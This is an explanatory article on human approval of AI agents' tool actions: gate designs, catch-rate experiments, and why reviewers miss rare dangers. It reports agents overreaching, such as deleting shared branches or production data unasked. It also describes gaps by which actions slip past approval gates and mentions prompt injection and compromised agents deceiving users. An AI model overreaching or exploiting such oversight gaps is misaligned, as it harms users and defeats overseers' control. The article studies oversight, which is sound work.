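# Human review of AI agent actions before they run, and the limits of reviewer attention

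## What does it mean to review an agent's action before it runs?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools, such as a shell (the text window in which programmers type commands), a browser, an email account or a payment service. An agent's mistake can delete a file, send a message to the wrong person or spend money, whereas a chatbot's mistake produces a wrong sentence. Many designers therefore place an approval gate between the agent and its tools, which holds a proposed action until a person or an automated check allows it. When a person does the checking, the software shows them a permission prompt, a message asking them to allow or refuse one proposed action.

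Reviewing an agent's actions before they run is a simple idea, but it relies heavily on the reviewer's attention. A busy agent can ask for approval dozens or hundreds of times a day, and nearly every request is harmless. Whether the rare harmful one gets stopped depends partly on how engineers build the approval system and partly on whether the reviewer is still reading each request.

### One action, from proposal to record

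*How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account from Anthropic, includes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in a software project. Some branches exist only on the programmer's own machine, and others are on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

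When an agent proposes an action, nothing has happened on the server yet. The model has only written a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and gives its inputs. Separate software runs the tool, so a person can review the call before it runs.

The software first checks the call against any standing rules, which someone has set in advance to "allow", "ask" or "never" for a whole class of actions. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026), a proposal for how to build software around agents, lists four possible results of such a check. The software can allow the action, block it, alter it before letting it through (for example, by blacking out a secret or capping an amount), or escalate it to a person. The branch deletion might match an "ask" rule. Programmers delete shared branches with a form of the command `git push`, so a user who has told the software to ask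 about every `git push` will get a prompt.

The agent then stops and waits for a reviewer's answer. In Agno, a toolkit for building agents, a developer can mark a tool as needing confirmation. Agno's *User Confirmation* describes how the run stops just before the call and is marked as paused. Meanwhile, the reviewer sees the proposed action and some context. In the branch example, the reviewer may see only the command, and a pattern such as `feature-*` doesn't show which branches it will match.

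The reviewer can allow or refuse an action, and some products offer other choices. In Anthropic's Claude Code, many prompts for shell commands include an option that approves the command and switches the session to automatic review for later ones.

If the reviewer allows the deletion, the software runs it. If not, the agent receives the refusal as the result of its call and continues, perhaps by asking which branches the user meant. Either decision should be recorded. Luo and Leon-Garcia would log the type of action, its inputs, the agents involved, the decision and the delay, which is enough for a colleague to find out later why a branch was deleted.

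Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, a survey of agents that operate ordinary software, that windows and files change while an agent works, so even a short delay can make a check out of date by the time the action runs. If a teammate pushes new work to an old branch while the deletion prompt is on the screen, approving the deletion also removes the new work, which the reviewer hasn't checked.

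### When the person acts

Approving individual actions is one of several ways to oversee an agent. These methods differ in when the person acts, and even more in what happens if the person does nothing.

| Form of oversight | When the person acts | If the person does nothing | The old branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules set beforehand | Before the task | The rule decides | A "never" rule stops deletions on the server |
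| Plan approval | After the agent proposes a plan | The agent does not start | The person strikes the server from the plan |
| Per-action approval | At each proposed action | The action waits or lapses | The person reads the command and answers |
| Live watching with a stop button | While the agent works | The agent carries on | The person must press stop before the deletion finishes |
| Review afterwards | When the work is done | The result stands | The person notices the loss and looks for a copy |

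Per-action approval and live watching both put a person at a screen while an agent works, but if the person does nothing, the agent stops under per-action approval and continues under live watching. A deletion takes about a second, so someone watching live can rarely press the stop button in time. Review afterwards suits changes that the user can undo, such as edits to files whose earlier versions the project keeps.

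People speak of a "human in the loop" when a person takes part in each decision, and of a "human on the loop" when a person could step in but need not. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that such phrases mostly serve to make systems sound safe. They trace the image to early work on remotely operated machines, where a person was part of a control loop, receiving information from sensors and sending instructions back. A colleague who promises to "keep you in the loop" means an information loop, in which you hear what is going on but aren't expected to act. Because the same phrase covers both, a company can truthfully claim a human in the loop when that person is only kept informed.

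Wilson and colleagues want to drop the metaphor because a system that issues a decision, such as a triage recommendation, has no return path. That part of their argument fits agents poorly, because an agent reads the result of each command and then chooses the next, which forms a real loop that can include a person. Their complaint that the phrases are vague still applies. It is better to ask, as they would, whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or waits for a positive instruction, what the person can see, when the person can intervene, and whether intervening makes any difference.

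### Four outcomes and three rates

A proposed action is either bad or acceptable, and the reviewer either refuses it or allows it. Bad actions include overreach, which means doing something beyond what the user asked for or authorised. The branch deletion is overreach, although the command is ordinary and would be fine if the user had asked for the server to be cleared. Nobody can tell whether an action is bad from the text of the command alone.

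Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are bad.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer allows |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad actions | 8 | 2 |
| 9,990 acceptable actions | 100 | 9,890 |

The catch rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer refuses, here 8 out of 10, or 80%. Engineers often report the false-negative rate instead, which is the share of bad actions that the reviewer lets through, here 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses, here 100 out of 9,990, or about 1%. The base rate is the share of all proposed actions that are bad, here 10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%.

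The base rate has a surprisingly strong grip on what review feels like from the inside. Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate. The share of refusals that hit a bad action is then

*bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

With the numbers above, 8 of the reviewer's 108 refusals, or about 7%, stop harmful actions. The rest hold up harmless work, even though this reviewer is good at the job.

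The table also shows that an approval rate reveals little about how carefully someone reviews. The reviewer in the example approves 98.9% of requests, and someone who clicks "allow" without reading approves 100%. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts, which is consistent with either careful or careless review. Measuring a catch rate requires actions already known to be bad, so the company also planted dangerous commands for paid testers to review.

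### How products have built the gate

OpenAI's Operator, a browser agent released as a research preview in January 2025, is an early, well-documented case. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users before adding safeguards, and counted 13 errors. Users could have reversed eight within minutes. The other five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong recipient and a medication reminder with the wrong date.

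OpenAI answered with three safeguards. It trained the model to ask for confirmation before completing a purchase, sending an email or otherwise changing something in the world, and to refuse some tasks, such as banking transactions. On sensitive sites such as email, it also added a "watch mode" that paused the agent whenever the user went inactive or left the page. Watch mode is a rare attempt to stop an agent when the person stops watching, but it could not tell whether a user who stayed on the page was paying attention.

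On a test set of 607 tasks, the model requested confirmation in 92% of the cases that called for it, and OpenAI later reported 94% for a successor. These figures measure how often the model requested confirmation, not how many bad actions were stopped, because the person must also refuse. If the model requests confirmation for 90% of bad actions and the person refuses half of those, the safeguard stops 45% of all bad actions. Operator's design had another weakness, since its confirmations depended on the judgement of the same model whose mistakes they were supposed to catch.

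Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets developers decide when an agent must ask the user before acting. Its *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes two tiers of validation, using the example of an assistant that handles staff holidays. In the first, user confirmation, the assistant can look up a leave balance without asking, but the employee must confirm or reject any request to book, change or cancel leave. The second, return of control, gives the employee an editable form. If the requested leave begins on a Sunday, the employee can correct the date, and the company's own application then submits the request instead of the agent.

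Editing lets a reviewer fix errors that a yes-or-no question would only send back, but the edited action may no longer match what the agent checked. If the agent has checked a request for three days against a balance of five, and the employee then changes the three to 100, the application has to check again. AWS still documented both tiers in the summer of 2026. Its *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* recommends the simpler one, yes-or-no confirmation, as a defence against prompt injection, in which hostile text that the agent reads steers it towards an attacker's goals.

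Coding agents give users the most choice over how much to review. As of late 2026, Anthropic offers six permission modes in Claude Code. The last column shows how each mode handles the branch deletion if the user has set no rules of their own.

| Mode | What runs without asking a person | The branch deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | File reads and read-only commands | Prompts the user |
| Accept edits | Also file edits and common file commands in the project folder | Prompts the user |
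| Plan | Research; edits wait for approval of the plan | Belongs in the plan, and the user's answer sets the mode for carrying it out |
| Auto | Whatever an automated reviewer allows | The automated reviewer should block it |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no prompt in Manual mode | The software refuses it |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Runs at once |

Claude Code used to start in Manual mode. On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for its individual and team plans, and more recent versions extend it to every plan for people working in a terminal or in the editor VS Code. In auto mode, an automated reviewer, which is a model that allows or blocks actions in place of a person, makes most of the decisions that used to produce prompts. The software still asks a person when a rule requires it, or after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session.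 New users who want to approve each action themselves now have to opt in, except in organisations that use the configuration for American health-privacy law, where sessions still start in Manual mode. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a comparable Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode, according to Anthropic, a competitor.

### Two conditions for review to protect anyone

An action must wait for its review, but software can fail to hold it in several ways. One is to leave a route around the review gate. Luo and Leon-Garcia insist that every relevant route to tools, data and outside services must pass through the gate, but real gates have gaps. Claude Code's special check on deleting critical folders covers two deletion commands, and Anthropic warns that other commands can delete the same folders. Software can also fail by telling the model not to act instead of blocking the action. When a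 user opens a terminal session with bypass permissions available, Claude Code still tells the model to plan without editing, but if the model tries an edit anyway, the edit runs.

A reviewer may also leave a prompt unanswered. If the system eventually treated that as approval, the prompt would only notify the reviewer and delay the action. Claude Code takes a safer approach to deleting critical folders. In auto mode, its terminal prompt for these deletions has a two-minute countdown, and the software refuses the command if no one answers in time.

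The other condition is that the reviewer must be able and willing to refuse. To be able to refuse, the reviewer needs enough information to recognise a bad action, enough time to think, and the authority to block it. It is harder to ensure that the reviewer is willing. The person at the prompt is usually the one who wants the task finished, and refusing takes effort now to avoid a harm that will probably not occur. After enough harmless prompts, many people stop considering whether they should approve the action. This loss of scrutiny is called approval fatigue, and Anthropic gave it as a reason for building auto mode.

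A gate can fully meet the first condition without meeting the second. Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype of their design and ran it 50 times on each of three test applications. They had a script approve every request for human review so that the runs could finish unattended. The prototype intercepted the actions, paused, received an approval and logged it, which was all they wanted to demonstrate. If an employee approved every prompt without reading it, the log would look much the same apart from the approver's name.

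## How often do reviewers catch a bad action?

Most of the evidence about catch rates comes from experiments in which the organisers plant something bad and see whether people notice. In the largest experiment on permission prompts, the catch rate was 13.6%. Rates in smaller studies ranged from 28% to 76%, under conditions quite different from daily work with an agent.

### One dangerous command per session

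Anthropic published the largest experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become Claude Code's default. Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not for which behaviour. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

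Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command and the rest approved it. The margin of error is about two percentage points either way. The automated reviewer in auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. People refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

That fall is hard to interpret because each tester met only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the organisers chose when to make the swap, or how many sessions reached 50 prompts. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, they would be overrepresented among the late cases, and part of the fall would come from this difference in who was tested.

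The announcement also doesn't give a false alarm rate for the testers. Late in a session, they caught 5% of dangerous commands, but a tester who refused 5% of all prompts at random would catch the same share without reading any of them. The catch rate is also close to the 3% of prompts that ordinary Claude Code users refuse, according to the same announcement, though those users are a different group doing different work.

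The testers had nothing to lose, which probably lowered the catch rate. Someone who assumes that a vendor's test machine is disposable has little reason to refuse a deletion. But the testers also knew they were under evaluation, and the command was clearly dangerous, both of which should have raised the rate. Real overreach, like the deletion of the shared branches, often looks routine. It is also unclear how well the testers could read shell commands. The announcement's text calls them professional testers, while the caption of its chart, which the software developer Simon Willison describes on his weblog, calls them "paid developers".

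The publisher, Anthropic, also has an interest in the result because it makes auto mode and used the experiment to justify switching customers to it. An outside vendor recorded the answers, but the announcement doesn't include the commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve a dangerous command in the middle of other work, but weaker evidence of the exact catch rate of engineers who are protecting their own production systems.

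### What approval rates in real use can show

Real users have something to lose, but most of the published figures on them are approval rates. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August it gave a figure of 97%, which it took as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex.

But careful reviewers approve nearly everything too. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, a perfect reviewer refuses that one and approves the other 999, which gives an approval rate of 99.9%. Users who approve 97% are refusing 30 actions in every 1,000, far more than the number of bad ones. With *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false alarm rate, as before, the approval rate is

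1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

When the base rate *b* is 0.001, raising the catch rate from zero to 100% lowers the approval rate by only a tenth of a percentage point. The approval rate depends almost entirely on how often reviewers refuse harmless actions. The table compares four hypothetical reviewers at this base rate.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
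| Approves everything unread | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Refuses bad actions and nothing else | 100% | 0% | 99.9% |
| Refuses 3% of prompts at random | 3% | 3% | 97% |
| Refuses every bad action and 2.9% of harmless ones | 100% | 2.9% | 97% |

The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, agents may have proposed fewer unwanted actions, or the users who objected most may have moved to another mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, and how much time and energy they have. A click on "allow" could reflect any of these. Anthropic also found that users reject an agent's plans far more often than its individual actions, which is a better hint that they approve actions out of habit.

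Approval rates also leave out actions that no person sees. In June 2026, by Anthropic's count, 49.5% of active users who ran Claude Code in a terminal had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt. For 5%, the rule covered every shell command. Another 43% had allowed programs such as Python, which can run almost anything, so the effect was much the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. If bad actions were spread evenly across sessions, and reviewers caught 13.6% of those they saw, these unprompted sessions alone would lower the overall catch rate to about 10%.

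Bad actions get past people in real work. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, rating how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action about as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These figures don't give a catch rate, because they cover only flagged sessions and there is no matching count of bad actions that users refused. Some of the actions may also have run under a standing rule, without the user approving them individually.

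### The same reviewers over seven months

Following the same people over time at least shows whether their behaviour changes. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers of pull requests, which are proposals to merge changes into a shared software project. Reviewing a pull request resembles an approval gate because a person can object before the changes are merged. Unlike Anthropic's testers, these reviewers were looking after real projects.

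The researchers used public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They tracked 11,429 reviews over seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests written by AI agents. They put each person's reviews in order and divided the whole set into tenths by experience. Approvals rose from 27.9% of reviews in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. These approval rates look low beside Claude Code's because most of the remaining reviews contained only comments.

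The change was smaller between the first and second half of each person's reviews, where approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving, and 20% didn't change.

The code may have improved, since the companies behind the four main agents in the data all updated them during 2025. A careful reviewer should approve more when there is less to object to. Yu and colleagues looked for signs that would distinguish better code from less careful review.

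The typical pull request in the study stayed about the same size, so the agents weren't winning approval by sending smaller changes. Their changes could still have been better written. In the same projects, approvals of human-written pull requests fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, while approvals of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. This counts against the idea that reviewers had grown more lenient towards everyone, but improving agents would produce the same pattern.

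A more useful test separates the effect of the date from that of the reviewer's experience. Approval should depend on the date if new versions of the agents explain the rise, and on how many reviews a person has already done if practice changed the reviewers. Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model containing both factors to each of 343 reviewers. More experience was associated with more approval for 65% of them, and a later date for 46%. This suggests, though not decisively, that the reviewers changed. Each person's number of reviews rises with the date, so the two effects are hard to separate. People may also learn which jobs an agent does well and give it more of those, in which case the code would improve with the reviewer's experience.

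Comments also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approvals rose most tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues read this as declining effort, but good code also leaves less to comment on, and an approval needs fewer comments than a request for changes. Their comparison between agents gives mixed evidence. Among people who reviewed several agents, approvals rose by roughly nine or ten points for each of three products (GitHub Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Devin), which would be a coincidence if better code were the whole explanation. In the full group, only Copilot's rise was clearly larger than chance would explain.

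Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the code's quality. A slow loss of scrutiny explains their data better than improved code alone does, but the data can't show that more bad changes got through.

### Defects planted in finished code

In a laboratory, experimenters know which code is defective because they put the defects there. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave each of 36 programmers six short Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a requirement or failed on an unusual input. The instructions warned everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

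The tasks came in two rounds of three. In the first round, participants found and repaired the silent defect in 10 of 36 tasks, or 28%. They then saw how their solutions had really performed, and in the second round they succeeded in 18 of 35, or 51%. A reviewer at an approval gate has an easier job, since they can refuse a bad action without repairing it. Even so, counting defects that participants recognised but didn't repair would raise the success rate only slightly.

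In 65 of the 71 tasks with silent defects, the programmer did more than the compulsory check, but often the extra checking couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal the error, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero. Participants produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in 35 tasks, but in five of those they looked at it without realising what it meant. They improved in the second round because their tests were better aimed; they were no more likely than before to do extra checking.

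Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect or failed to repair it, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of that gap must be repair time, since participants who didn't notice the defect didn't try to fix it.

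Success also depended on the task and the participant's programming skill. Participants resolved 8% of the defects in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also looked at whether participants resolved silent defects after an agent had visibly failed. Participants resolved 12 of 24 (50%) when the defect came in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. The researchers call this result suggestive. A single success may have been enough to cancel the effect of seeing the failure, but only six people were in the group that had a correct task in between, the tasks differed in difficulty, and over the whole experiment participants resolved about 40% of silent defects whether or not they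 had already seen a failure.

This evidence comes from reviews of finished code, not planned actions. The programmers could run the code as often as they liked, whereas someone facing a permission prompt can't test a deletion first. But a subtle error in a calculation is harder to recognise than a clearly dangerous command. The catch rates therefore don't transfer to approval gates. The finding about confidence is more likely to transfer, because a reviewer who misses a bad action doesn't find out until the damage shows.

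### Experiments with higher catch rates

People did much better in two experiments on planned actions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to allow or refuse requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchasing. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces. Those who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, refused 45% of the unsafe requests. Those who used the best interface, which also showed the user's original instruction, the exact action and its connection to earlier steps, refused 76%. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested people from outside the software industry. The group that decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of overreach and allowed 94.1% of the actions that their task required.

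| Experiment | What people reviewed | How much of it was bad | Catch rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Prompts during coding work, sometimes more than 50 | One prompt per session | 13.6% | Not published |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code in 6 tasks | Silent defects in 2 tasks, visible failures in 2 | 39% of silent defects | Not published |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 12 requests | Half | 45% | 8% |
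| Yan, per-action approval | 18 actions in plain language | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best interface | 12 requests with their history | Half | 76% | 14% |

Bad actions were far more common in the two experiments with the highest catch rates, and the sessions were short. Hossain's volunteers made only 12 decisions each after two practice rounds. Participants in both experiments also had nothing to do but supervise the agent, whereas Anthropic's testers were interrupted by prompts while coding. Yan's participants read descriptions in plain language, which are easier to judge than shell commands.

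Being busy with another task may make people much less likely to notice a bad action. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people completed realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the deception. They weren't answering permission prompts, so this figure isn't a catch rate, but it is closer to Anthropic's result than to Hossain's. The experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show how much each difference contributes.

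The false alarm rates are another reason not to expect a catch rate of 76% in daily use. Suppose reviewers with Hossain's best interface behaved the same way when only 1 action in 1,000 was bad. Out of 10,000 actions, they would stop seven or eight of the 10 bad ones and refuse about 1,400 harmless ones. Refusing one harmless action in seven is tolerable in a 20-minute experiment where half the requests are attacks, but someone trying to get work done would soon stop refusing so many. Real Claude Code users refuse only 3% of all prompts. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk once violations are rare, and they want future experiments to vary how common the violations are. Until such experiments are done, nobody knows how far the catch rate would fall.

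## Why do careful people miss rare dangers?

Psychologists studied this problem long before AI agents existed, because radar operators, baggage screeners, radiologists and pilots also spend hours checking things that are almost always fine. Their research offers five explanations. Attention fades over time, people are more likely to answer "nothing here" when dangers are rare, they stop noticing familiar warnings, they defer to machines that are usually right, and supervisors lose touch with work they no longer do. These explanations overlap, but they lead to different predictions about permission prompts.

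### Watching for a long time

In 1943, the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, describe the task he built to simulate the job in a laboratory. Observers watched a clock-like hand move around a plain white background in regular steps, and had to report when it occasionally made a double jump. Over a two-hour watch, detection dropped steeply in the first 30 minutes and then declined more slowly. Psychologists call this decline in detecting rare signals the vigilance decrement.

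Researchers still disagree about why people get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch. Overload theories hold that watching for a faint, rare signal is hard and uses up limited mental resources. Underload theories hold that watching is too dull to hold attention, so the mind wanders. Researchers test the two by changing how much people have to do. As *HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains, overload theories predict a sharper decline when people handle more tasks at once, and underload theories predict a decline when they have too little to do.

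Experiments have supported both predictions. In one that Hemmerich and colleagues cite, performance declined under light and heavy loads but held steady under a moderate one, although later work didn't always reproduce this. The early underload theories, which blamed low arousal, also didn't easily explain why people find such dull work tiring and stressful, according to *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance*. In a newer account, performance declines because people's priorities shift as they unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing to watch against whatever else they could be doing. This seems to fit a programmer who has a permission prompt on one screen and their own work on the other.

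It is also unclear whether people get worse at telling a signal from the background or only become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Several recent studies in the review by Hemmerich and colleagues point to reluctance and momentary lapses more consistently than to a loss of perception.

The decline isn't inevitable either. One study of people examining mammograms found no fall in their sensitivity over time, and the smooth curve in group averages fits few individuals well. The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that experimenters create the decline by making people keep watch for no good reason. Hemmerich and colleagues reply that similar declines occur in surveillance and in realistic studies of automated driving.

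Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment, whereas a permission prompt normally stays on the screen until someone answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance experiments and medical screening, where the image remains until the expert moves on. The vigilance decrement therefore applies most directly to a person who watches an agent live and can press a stop button. For permission prompts, it predicts that scrutiny will fall as the reviewer spends hours at the screen, even if few prompts appear, and recover at least partly after a rest.

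### Looking for something rare

People also miss rare things that stay in front of them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects. Each picture stayed up until the volunteer answered. When half of the pictures contained a tool, volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when a tenth of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. False alarms almost vanished, at 0.03%.

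Some misses in experiments like this happen because people who have answered "no" many times in a row press "no" again before they can stop themselves. They correct these mistakes if they get the chance. In harder searches, such as for guns and knives in realistic images of luggage, people still miss more threats when threats are rare, even if they can correct their last answer. Eye-tracking studies of baggage searches suggest one reason. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when threats are rare, people look at fewer of the objects in each image and answer "nothing there" sooner.

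Detection can fall much further as targets become rarer. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) found that the detection rate tracked the logarithm of a target's frequency, using data from a game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those appearing less than 0.15% of the time. An agent's user might see a particular kind of bad action, such as a leaked password, less often than that.

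The effect also appears among experts doing their real jobs. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the normal work of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. Because the test cases arrived slowly, they raised the share of cancers in the radiologists' workload only from about 0.3% to about 1%. The 14 radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half of the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers that the service had missed were found by all six.

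The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so the two settings differed in more than rarity. But they had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed real patients depended on them, and they still missed more there.

Most of this research suggests that people miss rare targets because they become less willing to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much stronger evidence before saying one was present, but their ability to tell targets from other objects didn't change reliably. The size of the shift may be exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger effects, which can be a sign that weak results went unpublished.

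Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people were told after every answer whether they had been right. Someone who keeps hearing that "nothing there" was correct learns how rare targets are. In some experiments without feedback, where people sorted items one at a time, rarity had the opposite effect, leading them to count more borderline items as targets. A permission prompt resembles that sorting task, which might make reviewers more suspicious over time, but the feedback they get probably teaches them to approve. After they approve a harmless command, the work visibly continues, and after they refuse one, it stalls. A bad action that they approve may show no sign of trouble for days.

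People may also miss rare targets partly because they get bored. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, gave 60 people 1,420 searches each for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the searches for one group and in a tenth for the other. After a quarter of the searches, the program asked whether the person had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and once the analysis accounted for this, the rarity of the targets did little more to predict misses. Their conclusion is milder than the title, since they think rarity also has some direct effect. The experiment didn't control when people's minds wandered, so it can't prove that mind wandering caused the misses, but it suggests that long watches and rare targets cause misses partly for the same reason.

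If the rarity effect applies to permission prompts, reviewers would catch a smaller share of bad actions when those actions are rare, or when reviewers think they are. A reviewer who expects no trouble could miss a dangerous command in the first prompt of the day.

### How few bad actions should a good reviewer catch?

A reviewer's catch rate depends on both sensitivity and criterion, which signal detection theory separates. Sensitivity (*d*′) is how well the reviewer can tell bad actions from acceptable ones. The criterion is how suspicious an action must look before the reviewer refuses it. Two reviewers with the same sensitivity can have very different catch rates if one needs an action to look more suspicious before refusing it.

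Suppose that each action gives the reviewer some level of suspicion, *x*. Acceptable actions average 0 and bad ones average 2, and each group varies around its average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Sensitivity, *d*′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, so here *d*′ = 2. This is slightly generous to the reviewer, since the catch rates and false alarm rates in Hossain et al. and in Yan imply values between about 1.3 and 1.8.

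A neutral criterion sits halfway between the two averages, at *x* = 1. The reviewer catches 84% of bad actions, missing only those that score more than one standard deviation below the average for bad actions. But 16% of acceptable actions also score above 1. If 10 out of 10,000 actions are bad, this reviewer stops about eight of them, along with almost 1,600 acceptable ones.

Suppose the reviewer wants to make as few mistakes as possible and counts a missed bad action and a needless refusal as equally serious. They should then refuse an action only if it is more likely to be bad than acceptable. If 1 action in 1,000 is bad, the odds are 999 to 1 that an action is acceptable before the reviewer looks at it. The reviewer should therefore refuse it only if the evidence they see is more than 999 times as likely to appear with a bad action as with an acceptable one.

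The two bell curves show how strong the evidence is. An action with suspicion *x* is *e*²ˣ⁻² times as likely to come from the bad group as from the acceptable group. Setting this equal to 999 and taking logarithms gives

2*x* − 2 = ln 999 ≈ 6.91, so *x* ≈ 4.45.

A typical bad action scores 2. Only about 0.7% of bad actions reach 4.45, which is 2.45 standard deviations higher. The best possible reviewer, by this measure, therefore lets through more than 99% of bad actions.

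In a million actions, of which 1,000 are bad, this reviewer catches seven of the bad ones and wrongly refuses about four safe ones, making about 997 mistakes. Someone who approves everything unread makes 1,000. The neutral reviewer, who catches 84% of the bad actions, makes nearly 159,000 mistakes, almost all of them refusals of safe actions. When danger is this rare, a reviewer who reads every prompt attentively can have almost the same record as one who reads none, so a low catch rate doesn't necessarily mean the reviewer was careless.

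A deleted database does far more harm than a needless refusal, which may waste only a few seconds. If a miss is *k* times as harmful as a needless refusal, the reviewer needs evidence favouring "bad" by only 999/*k* to 1 to justify refusing. The table gives the best criterion for several values of *k*, with the same sensitivity and base rate.

| Cost of a miss compared with a needless refusal | Refuse when *x* exceeds | Catch rate | Harmless actions refused per 10,000 proposed |
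|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4.45 | 0.7% | Fewer than 1 |
| 10 times | 3.30 | 10% | 5 |
| 100 times | 2.15 | 44% | 157 |
| 1,000 times | 1.00 | 84% | About 1,600 |

Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. In this model, that is the best catch rate for a reviewer who treats a miss as about 15 times as bad as a needless refusal. The match doesn't show that the testers reasoned this way. A plainly destructive command should score well above any of these thresholds, so missing one is harder to justify.

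The radiologists, at least, acted as if misses were very serious. In the clinic, they caught 70% of the cancers and flagged 20% of the planted healthy images, far more than the equal-cost rule would allow. But the model doesn't fully explain their results. In the laboratory session, they flagged 27% of the healthy images. If only their criterion had changed between the two settings, they should have flagged about 10% of the healthy images in the clinic, not 20%, while missing 30% of the cancers. They may therefore also have been slightly worse at telling the images apart in the clinic. Evans and colleagues say that being slow to report very unlikely events is usually wise but may serve people badly in medical screening.

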